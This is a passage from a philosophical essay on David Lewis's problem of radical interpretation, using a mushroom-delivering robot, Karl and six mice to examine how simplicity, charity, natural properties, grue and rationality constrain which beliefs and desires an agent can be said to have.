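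A stricter requirement is an environment in which the system's actual behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the system is deterministic. For the mushroom robot, suppose that success has a chance of 3/4 at each step until the robot departs from its actual policy, after which success is impossible. The robot's overall chance of success is 0.75 if it departs at the first step and 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94, if it departs at the second. If it never departs, it is certain to succeed eventually. On this interpretation, the robot believes that it may fail unless it does exactly what it does. This interpretation is also trivial, because we copied the policy into the robot's beliefs.

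Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to use the hatch. Its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always went through and if it always stayed put. This average can't be higher than both, so tossing the coin can't be the only optimal behaviour. But choosing at random can be the only optimal behaviour if we compare only systems with limited memory. Consider a driver who wants to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she continues with probability q at every exit, she succeeds with probability q · (1 − q), which is greatest when q is 1/2, so her only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit.

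Requiring Bayesian updating wouldn't exclude the trivial interpretations. If an interpretation is permissible now, we can get another permissible one after the next input by conditionalising on that input and on the system not having succeeded yet. The second condition is needed because only the first success counts. McGregor and colleagues accept that they have no way to say which permissible interpretation is better. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can compute.

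### With the decision rule held fixed

Lewis's problem is different because he assumes that agents maximise expected utility. This rules out the reversed planner, which picks the worst option, and the indifferent planner, which ignores the rewards. But the greedy pair is still possible, because its planner does maximise. To put that pair in Lewis's terms, we give a V of 1 to worlds where the robot goes through a clean hatch or stays put at a rusty one, and a V of 0 to the rest. The robot's opinion about K then makes no difference to what it does, so we can choose the simplest P that allows for every act and every piece of evidence.

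The trivial interpretations also carry over. Maximising the chance of success is the same as maximising expected utility if V is 1 at worlds where success ever occurs and 0 elsewhere. So the simplified goal doesn't make the result irrelevant to Lewis.

Reversed desires also return, because we can compensate for them by changing the robot's beliefs instead of its planner. Exchanging K and D at the original hatch has this effect:

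| World | Original P | Original V | Exchanged P | Exchanged V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and K | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| L and D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 10 |
| S and K | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| S and D | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |

Both assignments contain the same numbers, and for each act they pair the same probabilities with the same utilities. A measure of simplicity that depends only on this structure must score them equally. This is also true of all of Lewis's exchanges between equivalent worlds. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the rival pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair. Here the tie is exact, and we can break it only by considering what the worlds are like.

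### A privileged vocabulary

One way to measure simplicity is to describe the worlds in a language and compare the lengths of the descriptions. The result depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that we could invent one in which the sensible pair has the name "0" and every other pair has an enormously long name. They restrict their theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can turn one pair into another in the ways described above, but what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem.

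A defender of simplicity could say that some vocabularies are better than others because their basic words stand for privileged properties. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than "emeralds are green if I observe them and blue if I don't". The second hypothesis would be shorter in a language with basic words for grue and its counterpart for blue, where it would be "all emeralds are grue". If green is privileged and grue is not, we should measure simplicity in English, which makes many of the counterinductive assignments more complex than the sensible one.

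This is an improvement, but it doesn't exclude every rival. "The robot wants its mushrooms burnt" takes no more words than "the robot wants its mushrooms safe", and being burnt is as ordinary a property as being safe. The claim that the robot likes going through clean hatches is also short. More importantly, simplicity in this sense is no longer a formal constraint. If we favour green over grue because of what these properties are, we have already made an assumption about what agents believe. Lewis makes such an assumption openly, with his notion of natural properties.

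### Looking inside the agent

Perhaps we should look for more evidence instead of a better measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards make that likely, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because he seems confident, that he has the better hand. The rewards are exact opposites, but the algorithms in her head would also differ, since one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. To tell which algorithm she is using, however, we would have to know which of her internal states represent cards, just as we would have to know what the labels in the robot's database mean.

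Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test of this kind, which checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having certain beliefs, updating them and acting optimally for a certain goal. For the mushroom robot, such a test could exclude the greedy assignment, which doesn't use the stored probability of 0.6. But it couldn't exclude the assignment with K and D exchanged, which uses the same stored numbers in the same way and differs only in what they represent.

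Recent work on AI systems hasn't removed the problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) acknowledges that many attributions of belief may yield the same predictions, and that there may be no truth about which is correct. We can often work out an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food, but we are much less sure which desires to attribute to language models, if any. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that infers the beliefs, desires and goals of simulated agents from their movements. It can do so because its training data include the correct answers, and because it chooses from a fixed list of goals and of beliefs about which places are available. That list excludes absurd assignments, such as wanting burnt mushrooms or expecting unobserved places to break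 the usual patterns.

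## Lewis's constraints on what an agent may believe and desire

Engineers who give a program a fixed list of goals to choose from decide in advance what an agent may want. Lewis thinks every interpreter relies on assumptions of this kind. In 1974 he stated six principles for interpreting Karl. Four of them involve Karl's language, but we can apply the other two, the Rationalization Principle and the Principle of Charity, to the mushroom robot.

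### Good reasons for acting

Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should provide good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up, they should make that a good thing to happen at that moment. Lewis takes this to mean that Karl's behaviour must maximise expected utility. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement, such as Karl's fingers following a certain path. Signing a cheque doesn't count, because whether he is signing one depends partly on what he intends.

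Since the robot uses the jar, the Rationalization Principle excludes an assignment on which it wants its mushrooms burnt and knows what the jar and the furnace do. But the principle can't exclude the mirror image of the sensible assignment, on which the robot wants its mushrooms burnt and takes the jar for a furnace and the furnace for a jar. The principle is a formal constraint that compares expected utilities, regardless of whether a high utility belongs to worlds with safe mushrooms or to worlds with burnt ones. Lewis's later definition of fit is formal in the same way.

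### A shared method and shared values

The Principle of Charity concerns what Karl ought to believe and desire. On a crude version, we should ascribe our own beliefs and desires to him wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis thinks it is more charitable to take Karl's history into account. On his version, we should ascribe to Karl the mistakes we would have made in his place, but not those of our beliefs that his evidence gave him no reason to share.

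So Lewis compares how Karl and we form our opinions. Some common inductive method must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. Some common system of basic values must also yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs.

For example, suppose the robot has watched eight deliveries through hatches with a window, and the mushrooms survived five of them. It now stands in front of a hatch without a window. We have watched eight other deliveries, and only one succeeded. Suppose also that the shared method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a probability of success of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n trials.

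| | Deliveries watched | Mushrooms survived | Probability for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 8 | 5 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| We | 8 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

On the crude version of Charity, we assign the robot our own probability for K, 0.2. Its choices are compatible with this, since safe mushrooms may be worth 30 to it in state K and 5 in state D, as in the example of winter and summer. On Lewis's version, we should assign it 0.6, because applying our method to the robot's evidence gives that probability. Charity can therefore help to determine the robot's probability for K, which its preferences among all nine acts did not determine.

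The principle holds only roughly, because Karl's upbringing may have changed his inductive method and basic values. It may, for example, have taught him to beware of hasty generalisation or to like raw eel. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how training makes such changes, so Lewis leaves them out and warns against applying the principle too strictly.

How much Charity excludes also depends on what we count as a method. The robot has watched different deliveries than we have. If any function from evidence to beliefs counted as a method, a single method could take our evidence to our beliefs and the robot's evidence to certainty that the next hatch destroys mushrooms. The same problem arises for values. If we were certain of K and the robot were certain of D, a single V could rank the K worlds as we do and the D worlds in any order. So Charity has to require that the shared method and values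 be reasonable, not just that they exist. This part of Charity is not formal, because whether a method or values are reasonable depends on what the beliefs and desires are about.

### Reasonable priors and the saucer of mud

In the 1983 definition of fit, the agent's starting function P serves as the inductive method, and V contains the basic values. Lewis also requires both to be reasonable. We should ascribe attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life, including false beliefs if the agent has lived under deceptive conditions. We presume this reasonableness when we interpret the agent, but other considerations can defeat the presumption.

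The rival robot that is certain of D and likes carrying mushrooms to their destruction has seen five of eight deliveries succeed, but it gives the next one no chance of success. Nothing it has seen rules out K at a hatch without a window, so conditionalisation can't have reduced the probability of K to 0. Its starting function must have given K a probability of 0 before the robot had any evidence about hatches. This breaks no law of probability, but it isn't a reasonable way to start learning about hatches. The requirement of reasonable priors therefore excludes this robot, whatever we think of its desires.

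In other deviant assignments, only the desires are strange. The greedy robot, which likes standing in front of rusty hatches for its own sake, can give K the same reasonable probability, 0.6, as the original robot, so we need a constraint on V to exclude this assignment. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis rules out unintelligible basic desires, and his standard example is a desire for a saucer of mud. We can understand wanting mud to pot a plant, but not wanting a saucer of it for its own sake. A basic desire to stand in front of rusty hatches seems no easier to understand.

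Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, shows how such desires would enter an interpretation. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. We could say that she wants a saucer of mud and believes she will get one by ordering the soup. This gets harder to maintain once the waiter brings the soup and Mary sees it. But a stubborn interpreter can say that she wanted mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved, and now believes she has some.

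The constraint on V is harder to apply to the robot. A robot that wants mushrooms in a store and has no interest in eating them already has values somewhat different from ours. If we call a basic desire for burnt mushrooms unreasonable, we need some reason to treat it differently from a basic desire for stored ones.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in a 1955 book. Slightly simplified, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect other emeralds to be like the ones we have seen, should we expect them to be green or grue? If they are grue, any not examined before that date are blue.

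The same question arises at the hatch. Say that a hatch *shams* if it keeps mushrooms while someone is watching or destroys them while nobody is. In all five successful deliveries that the robot watched, the hatch shammed, and in the other three it didn't. We can apply Laplace's rule to shamming as easily as to keeping mushrooms:

| | Watched deliveries | Probability for the next hatch | Resulting probability for K |
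|---|---|---|---|
| The hatch keeps mushrooms | 5 of 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The hatch shams | 5 of 8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The next hatch has no window, so it shams only if it destroys the mushrooms, which gives D a probability of 0.6 and K 0.4. The assignment that exchanges K and D has these same probabilities, and on it the robot wants the mushrooms destroyed at this hatch. So a robot with the exchanged assignment follows Laplace's rule as faithfully as the original robot does, from the same evidence. To exclude this assignment, we have to say that a reasonable agent generalises about keeping mushrooms and not about shamming.

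Weatherson argues that everyone needs some distinction like this. Besides grue, we can define "gred" (green if I observe it and red if I don't), "grurple" (green if I observe it and purple if I don't) and so on. If all these properties were on a par, the emeralds we have seen would give us equal reason to expect the next one to be green, blue, red or purple. The argument generalises, so we could never learn from experience about anything we haven't observed.

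### Natural properties

Lewis uses natural properties to draw the distinction. In his terminology, a property is any class of possible things, however miscellaneous, so properties divide reality at its joints "and everywhere else as well". Being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, in this world and others. Being grue is also a class, and so is every collection that nobody could describe. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike.

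A small minority of properties are natural. Things that share them resemble one another, and they are the properties that matter to what things can cause. Lewis is neutral about what makes them natural. David Armstrong believed in universals, which are literally present in each of the things that have them, and a property might be perfectly natural if the things that have it are exactly the things that share some universal. We could also treat naturalness, or a suitable relation of resemblance, as a basic fact that needs no explanation.

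Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains that for Lewis a property's degree of naturalness depends on the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. Being green is not perfectly natural, but it is more natural than being grue, because defining grue requires the definitions of both green and blue, and something about who examines what. Shamming likewise takes longer to define than keeping mushrooms.

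Natural properties constrain the interpretation of an agent through Charity. An interpreter should presume that the agent is inclined to believe that things are green rather than grue. Likewise, in Lewis's example, the interpreter should presume a basic desire for long life rather than a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks. Contents that involve very unnatural properties are less *eligible*, so we shouldn't ascribe them without a special reason. The exchanged robot expects the hatch to sham and wants it to, and both attitudes have less eligible contents than the ones we originally ascribed.

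Lewis applies the same idea to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. When a schoolchild sees a plus sign and intends to add, the puzzle is to explain why she doesn't instead intend to "quadd", which is like adding for small numbers but always yields 5 if one of the numbers is above a certain bound. Her dispositions may not settle this, because with such large numbers she would give up and complain that the problem is too hard. Lewis answers that quadding is less natural than adding, since its definition has an extra disjunction. If nothing about the child favours either interpretation, the correct one by default is that she intends to add. She could still intend to quadd, for instance if she explicitly decided to do so from tomorrow on to tease philosophers, but then something about her would not fit the ordinary interpretation.

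Naturalness is only one part of Charity. Schwarz notes that a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Being burnt is likewise no less natural than being safe, so naturalness can't rule out the mirror-image robot, which wants all its mushrooms burnt and believes the jar is a furnace. The robot's beliefs are unreasonable if it has seen what jars and furnaces do. Without such evidence, only the constraint on basic values can rule it out.

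Schwarz even doubts that we need naturalness. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved is more unusual than a desire for mud, so perhaps the ordinary presumptions about what people believe and want already exclude it. He suggests replacing the general principle with its instances, such as that people don't generally believe that soup turns into a kangaroo when unobserved. But there are endlessly many properties like shamming, most of which nobody has thought of. It is hard to see how common sense could contain a presumption against each of them unless those presumptions follow from a general preference for properties like green over properties like grue. The preferred properties needn't be the ones Lewis calls natural, and Schwarz thinks a subjective notion of naturalness might be enough.

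### Do natural properties attract reference?

Lewis first uses eligibility to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam about language. Suppose an interpretation of our words is correct whenever it makes our ideal theory of the world true. If the theory is consistent and the world is large enough, countless interpretations are then correct, and they assign very different things to our words. Lewis replies that some things are more eligible to be referred to than others. His cat Bruce is highly eligible, because natural properties such as density and chemical composition change abruptly where Bruce ends. Whatever matter fills the cat-shaped region a few steps behind Bruce is less eligible, because it has no such boundary.

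Lewis is widely read as holding that a word means whatever best balances fitting our use of the word with being natural. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, since natural properties seem to attract our words. Williams gives the example of "mass" in Newton's writings. Newton's use of the word fits both rest mass and the sum of rest mass and kinetic energy, which he had no reason to distinguish. If he was talking about rest mass all along, something other than his usage must have determined that.

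Williams also explains why eligibility might matter to meaning. In 1975 Lewis held that the right grammar for a language, including its assignment of meanings to words, is the best one by our usual standards for theories, which include simplicity. How simple a theory is depends on the language in which we state it, as we saw with the language in which the sensible pair is named "0". In 1983 Lewis proposed to measure simplicity in a language whose predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties. A grammar that assigns more natural meanings is shorter in that language, so eligibility is just simplicity measured this way.

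In *Against magnetism*, Schwarz argues that there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed reference magnetism, and that Lewis's account of language provides good reasons against it. On that account, the members of a community have a convention to utter certain sentences only in certain situations. The convention consists in their intentions and expectations, so the conditions under which a sentence is true can't be a secret from them, as they could be if reference magnetism were true. In an example from Schwarz's 2006 draft, someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Under reference magnetism, the word might mean only the members of the administration, without anybody knowing, because they form a far more natural class.

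Weatherson agrees that naturalness has no direct influence on what words mean, but he gives it a larger role than Schwarz does. On his reading, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, and reasonableness affects which interpretation of people is charitable. The charitable interpretation determines what they believe and desire, which in turn determines what their sentences mean. He thinks "use plus naturalness" is a rule of thumb that gives wrong results in extreme cases. Suppose an interpretation makes all our sentences truths about some mathematical model built from very natural parts. When O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", Daniels walks to the fridge. We can explain the walk if Daniels has learnt where the beer is, but not if he has learnt a fact about the model. So the mathematical interpretation makes Daniels irrational, however natural the meanings it assigns.

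Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride defend the widespread reading. As Schwarz reports in *Lewis on magnetism*, they argue that Lewis's earlier work explained only how whole sentences get their truth conditions, so reference magnetism could explain how single words get their reference without contradicting anything he had said. Schwarz isn't convinced, and the 1983 paper supports him and Weatherson on one point. After answering Putnam, Lewis concedes that Putnam's problem leaves out thought and communication, and he starts again with beliefs and desires. Here the constraint applies to what a person's states, taken as a whole, are about. It doesn't require her brain to contain words, so we can use it for the robot even if its database consists of serial numbers.

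The naturalness Lewis needs may not be the kind he describes. Weatherson points out that colours are easy to generalise about, although they play no central role in the laws of nature. Being an electron is highly natural, but this helps us generalise about electrons only if we know it. For Lewis, the content of a belief is also a property that the believer ascribes to herself, such as being in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, from emeralds to donkeys, so things that share it need hardly resemble each other. Being in a world where all emeralds are grue is no worse in this respect. Weatherson concludes that what matters is how much evidence we need before we may reasonably believe something. He leaves open whether this depends on physics or on how humans in fact generalise.

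Definitions in terms of physics also face a practical problem, since Williams says that he has no idea what a microphysical definition of an ordinary thing like a shoe would look like. We could instead treat "more natural than" as basic, but we need to compare whole interpretations, which assign many properties at once. Suppose three interpretations A, B and C differ in what they assign to "rock", "tree" and "human". For "rock", A's candidate is the most natural, followed by B's and C's. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Without a measure of how much more natural one property is than another, we can't say which interpretation is best.

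### Substantive rationality

In his later book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) builds the theory on rationality from the start. He begins with perception and intention. A thermostat's metal strip bends by different amounts at different temperatures, and each bend represents the temperature that should produce it if the thermostat is working properly. In roughly the same way, a perception represents what should produce it, and an intention represents what it should bring about. For the beliefs and desires in between, Williams adds facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. The correct interpretation of the agent's inner states is the one that makes the agent most rational.

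Rationality here has to be substantive, meaning that the agent responds to the reasons it has. Structural rationality, such as having coherent beliefs and choosing suitable means to one's ends, would only give us the formal constraints again. The exchanged robot is structurally perfect, so it is less rational than the original only if five successful deliveries are a better reason to expect another success than to expect the next hatch to sham.

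In his *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams argues that we are justified in believing good explanations of what we have observed, and that unnatural properties don't make good explanations. Imogen Dickie objected with a story about Sally, who sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, but a demon with a tennis racquet is deflecting the balls at whim. Colours explain nothing in this world, so an unnatural variant of red would explain no less than red does. It seems to follow that Sally is no more rational if her belief is about red than if it is about the unnatural variant, yet surely she is.

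Williams answers that a good explanation doesn't have to be true. Sally reasoned well from misleading data, and she would not have if she had used the unnatural variant. He supports this with a view of justification adapted from Alvin Plantinga, on which a method of forming beliefs has to be reliable only in normal worlds, and he counts the demon's world as abnormal. On this view, a belief like the robot's 0.6 for K stays justified even if the hatches really do sham, with a demon burning the mushrooms whenever nobody is looking, because the robot's evidence still supports 0.6.

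Siantonas (2023) develops a related theory, on which the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent best disposed to know things. Knowledge requires truth, so the demon's world might be a harder case for this theory than for Williams's.

### What kind of constraints are these?

For Lewis, nothing counts as Karl's beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to the principles. He would like to claim that this is true by definition, but he doesn't press the claim, because how determinate facts about meaning are is itself in question. It is enough for him that the principles are very firmly built into what we all believe. If we added obscure scientific discoveries to them, we would no longer be talking about beliefs and desires.

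Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that Karl believes what he does, and charity fits this aim poorly because it refers to our own views. Lewis imagines someone objecting that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer for someone who has to interpret Karl, but it doesn't explain what makes the interpretation true. If the standard were whatever the interpreter finds reasonable, two interpreters with different values could ascribe different desires to the same robot, and neither would be wrong. Schwarz also objects that we can't explain what it takes to have beliefs and desires in terms of the content of our own. He instead lists the presumptions themselves, such as that people have no basic desire for a saucer of mud. The list doesn't refer to us, and it would stay the same even if we came to want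 mud.

In 1983 Lewis treats the presumption in favour of natural properties as part of what determines content. On his view, a thought has the content that the best interpretation gives it, and part of what makes an interpretation good is that it assigns natural properties. He compares this with his account of laws of nature, on which a law is a regularity that belongs to the best system for describing the world, so it is no surprise that laws are fairly simple. He rejects the views that the presumption is a psychological discovery that people mostly think about fairly natural properties, that it is a bold assumption we make without evidence when we interpret one another, and that properties are natural because we think about them. Each of these views requires that we can find out what people think about before we distinguish natural from unnatural properties, and Lewis sees no way to do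 this.

Williams takes the constraints to be facts about what is rational, which he treats as basic to the theory alongside the physical facts. This explains better than a list would why the presumptions belong together, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But anyone who hoped to explain belief in physical terms now has to explain justification as well. Lewis may have to do the same, since according to Weatherson he too came to believe in substantive facts about what is rational.

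One might suspect that philosophers will keep adding constraints until they get the right answer, and Lewis comes close to saying so. If someone proved to him that all the known constraints allow two perfect but different solutions, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He accepts some indeterminacy where no solution is perfect and different compromises are equally good, as perhaps with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Schwarz thinks our words obviously have a fairly determinate interpretation, but he considers it a philosophical prejudice to think it is perfectly determinate.

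The robot's beliefs about the hatch illustrate the difference. Laplace's rule is one reasonable method for setting them, but another is to expect the observed frequency to continue, which gives K a probability of 0.625 after five successes in eight trials. If we also change the utility of safe mushrooms from 10 to 9.6 in state K and to about 10.7 in state D, all the robot's acts keep their expected utilities. This assignment isn't perverse, and it is hard to think of a platitude about belief that would exclude it.

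## Whether the constraints leave room for irrational and unusual agents

People often hold unreasonable beliefs. Someone may read the safety statistics, still be convinced that her plane will crash, and take the train instead. An interpreter could explain her choice equally well by saying that she knows planes are safe but can't stand sitting in them. If the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is always the most reasonable one that fits her behaviour, it is hard to see how she could believe that the plane will crash.

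Buchanan and Dogramaci (2023), in *Representation and Rationality*, turn this worry into an objection to Lewis, Williams and Adam Pautz. They attribute to all three a thesis they call Rationality-Max, on which an assignment is correct because it makes the agent as rational as possible overall. Overall rationality includes both epistemic rationality (having beliefs that one's sensory evidence justifies) and practical rationality (being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true). They argue that the thesis fails whether a body of evidence justifies several sets of beliefs or only one.

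### If evidence allows several opinions

Suppose Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. According to permissivism, his evidence may allow him either to believe that the next one will be green or to stay undecided. Buchanan and Dogramaci assume that he could then do either. So there could be two Karls with the same evidence, one bold and one cautious, who both go looking for the next emerald. The bold Karl goes because he loves green emeralds and expects to find one, while the cautious Karl goes partly because he also loves blue emeralds and thinks this one might be blue. If they would act alike in every other situation too, Rationality-Max can't explain why their beliefs differ, because their evidence and dispositions are the same.

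Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that the two Karls could have the same desires. This is doubtful, because they would respond differently if someone offered them a ticket that pays a dollar if the emerald is green. If the bold Karl gives green a probability of 0.9, the cautious one gives it 0.6, and they care equally about money, only the bold one will pay 80 cents for the ticket. Buchanan and Dogramaci don't let an interpreter ask what Karl would do if we stipulated quite different beliefs for him, but the offer would just give him more evidence.

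Their more general argument avoids this problem by letting the desires differ. Practical rationality excludes only certain combinations of beliefs and desires, so we can pair any beliefs that the evidence permits with desires that make sense of what Karl does. In the hatch example, 0.6 and 0.625 were both reasonable probabilities for K after five successes in eight deliveries, and a small change to the utilities made up for the difference. Lewis could say that it is indeterminate which of these probabilities the robot has. Buchanan and Dogramaci don't object to indeterminacy as such, but they think believing and staying undecided are two distinct possibilities for Karl. Calling his state indeterminate in both cases would lose that distinction.

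Stricter standards of rationality might help settle what Karl believes. Pautz thinks it is rational for someone in pain to want it to stop, and Williams thinks that perfectly rational agents respect certain moral demands. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that neither standard has anything to do with Karl's opinion about an emerald, and that creatures that never feel pain can have beliefs too. To settle what Karl believes, we would need a rational requirement on how much to want green or blue emeralds, and they find the idea of such a requirement absurd.

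### If evidence allows only one opinion

According to the opposite view, uniqueness, a body of evidence always justifies exactly one set of beliefs. If this is right, Rationality-Max gives Karl definite beliefs but makes him too rational. We ascribe to him the beliefs his evidence justifies, then choose desires that make what he is disposed to do perfectly rational, given those beliefs. As long as some desires do this, Karl is never irrational, which is absurd.

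We can try this on a robot with a broken counter. It has watched eight deliveries, five of which succeeded, but the counter has recorded eight failures. Using Laplace's rule, the robot therefore stores a probability of 1/10 for K instead of 6/10. We would naturally say that it has an unjustified belief. But on another assignment, it has the justified probability of 0.6 and unusual desires:

| | Unjustified belief: K (0.1) | Unjustified belief: D (0.9) | Unusual desires: K (0.6) | Unusual desires: D (0.4) |
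|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms safe | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 22.5 |
| Mushrooms in hand | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Mushrooms burnt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both assignments give the first hatch a score of 1, staying put 2, and the linked hatch 9. On the second assignment, the robot knows the odds but cares over 13 times as much about safe mushrooms if the first hatch is set to destroy them. If it watches another successful delivery, the counter will record a ninth failure. To match the robot's behaviour after that, we have to change 1.67 to about 1.43 and 22.5 to 25. Evidence can't change a world's V, but we can get the same effect if V makes the value of safe mushrooms depend on how many successful deliveries the robot has seen.

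Lewis could reject these desires as unintelligible, like a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that any desire is irrational regardless of what else a person believes and does, at least where morality isn't involved. Even if a few desires are, an interpreter can still interpret Karl as almost perfectly rational. So Lewis has to count many desires as irrational to leave room for ordinary human irrationality.

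The robot example suggests that assignments of probabilities and utilities that involve strange desires may be more common than Buchanan and Dogramaci think. A taste for green emeralds may be arbitrary, but it is hard to understand someone whose concern for her mushrooms depends on how many deliveries she has seen succeed. Such desires are likely whenever we explain away an irrational belief, because they have to vary with the evidence as the belief did. But the belief is unreasonable too, so we would still have to explain why strange desires count against an assignment more than an unjustified belief does.

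### Near-enough rationality

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis never accepted Rationality-Max. Lewis did say that an agent's attitudes are roughly those that best rationalise her behaviour, but he also warned against making people too rational. On Elliott's reading, the role of belief and desire comes from everyday psychology, on which people have only "a modicum of rationality". We would like to live up to the ideal that Bayesian theory describes, but everyday psychology requires only that we come near enough. The best interpretation is the one that conforms best to everyday psychology. Since everyday psychology already allows for error, a typical person can be irrational, and an unusual person can be more irrational still.

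Elliott also explains that Lewis divides his constraints into principles of fit and principles of humanity. *Principles of fit* concern how a state with a certain content is connected to evidence, behaviour and other states. *Principles of humanity* concern the contents themselves, whatever the state's causes and effects, and include the presumptions about basic desires, inductive biases and natural properties. The principles of fit come first, and the principles of humanity mainly break ties, which Elliott compares to choosing a unit and a zero point for a temperature scale.

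Fit covers evidence and behaviour together. In Elliott's example, part of Karl's fear of clowns is that he would run away if he saw red noses and silly shoes, even if he never sees them. We would miss this if we compared his beliefs only with his actual evidence and his desires only with his actual behaviour, as some critics take Lewis to do. Buchanan and Dogramaci consider what Karl is disposed to do, so this criticism affects them less. But Lewis's definition of fit also requires conditionalisation to connect Karl's beliefs at different times, so we can't choose the most rational beliefs and desires for each moment separately.

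Elliott's reply avoids the conclusion that everyone must be perfectly rational, but it doesn't yet explain what makes someone irrational in one way rather than another. In the case of the broken counter, both assignments fit the robot's dispositions, as long as the assignment with the unjustified belief includes a starting function on which watched successes don't count in a hatch's favour. So the principles of fit favour neither assignment, and the principles of humanity count against both, because one has a strange starting function and the other has strange desires.

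Everyday psychology may be more helpful with people, since it includes some of their common mistakes. We expect people to overestimate dangers that frighten them, so we can say that the nervous traveller believes her plane will crash. But everyday psychology doesn't cover broken counters. To account for these and for the two Karls, Lewis can look at other agents of the same kind.

### Karl and others of his kind

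In *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) added a postscript to his article on Karl, admitting that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". He explains the mistake with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When a 58C is in a certain hardware state, it has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17. We interpret the state this way because of what it does in calculators of this model. Suppose that the state has unusual effects in one defective 58C. From this calculator alone, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing that number. But Lewis thinks we would rightly say that the number is in register 17, because the state counts as storing that number in any 58C.

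Similarly, Karl might believe that he is a fool and want to be famous, although the best interpretation of Karl alone would not assign him these attitudes. It is enough that he is in the states that the best interpretation of human beings in general identifies with this belief and this desire. Lewis calls an interpretation of a whole kind a scheme, and it assigns attitudes to every physical state that members of the kind might be in. The best scheme is the one that best fits the constraints overall, across all members of the kind at all times and some of the ways they might have been, so it can make poor sense of Karl and still be the best.

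Suppose the robot with the broken counter is one of a thousand robots of the same model. In the others, an entry of 0.1 for K typically results from seeing hardly any successes, and it makes them avoid the hatch. The best scheme therefore identifies this entry with a probability of 0.1 for K. The robot with the broken counter has the same entry, so it has the same belief, but without good evidence. Its utility entries are also ordinary, so we have no reason to say that it has strange desires.

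The same idea helps with the two Karls. Two robots of this model could act alike in every situation even though one stores 0.6 for K and the ordinary utilities, and the other stores 0.625 and the adjusted ones. These two probabilities have different effects in the rest of the thousand. Among robots with the ordinary utilities, for example, those that store 0.625 prefer the hatch to a sure outcome worth 6.1, and those that store 0.6 don't. So a scheme can assign different beliefs to two robots with the same evidence and dispositions, which Rationality-Max can't do.

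This solution works only if one part of the robot's state stores its probabilities and another part stores its utilities, so that the same probabilities can occur with different utilities in other robots. According to Elliott, Lewis didn't want to assume that people's states divide this way. He held that everyday psychology gives us no good guidance about the separate parts, and he treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit. If two whole systems have the same role throughout a population, looking at more people won't distinguish them.

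Lewis presents his view as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state could sometimes fail to play its usual role and the intuition that what Karl believes shouldn't depend on what happens in someone else. Lewis allows such failures as long as they are rare. He also holds that Karl's belief is a state inside Karl, although other people help to determine which belief it is.

### Six mice

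Lewis says a state plays a certain role in a population if, "with few exceptions", it has the right causes and effects in the members who are in that state. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, points out that this leaves open who the exceptions are. His example has six mice. A mouse can be in one of two mental states, Mₐ and M_b, which typically cause a-like and b-like behaviour respectively. Each mouse has five neurons of type a or type b.

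| Mouse | Neurons | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a a a a a | a-like |
| 2 | a a a a b | a-like |
| 3 | a a a b b | a-like |
| 4 | a a b b b | b-like |
| 5 | a b b b b | b-like |
| 6 | b b b b b | b-like |

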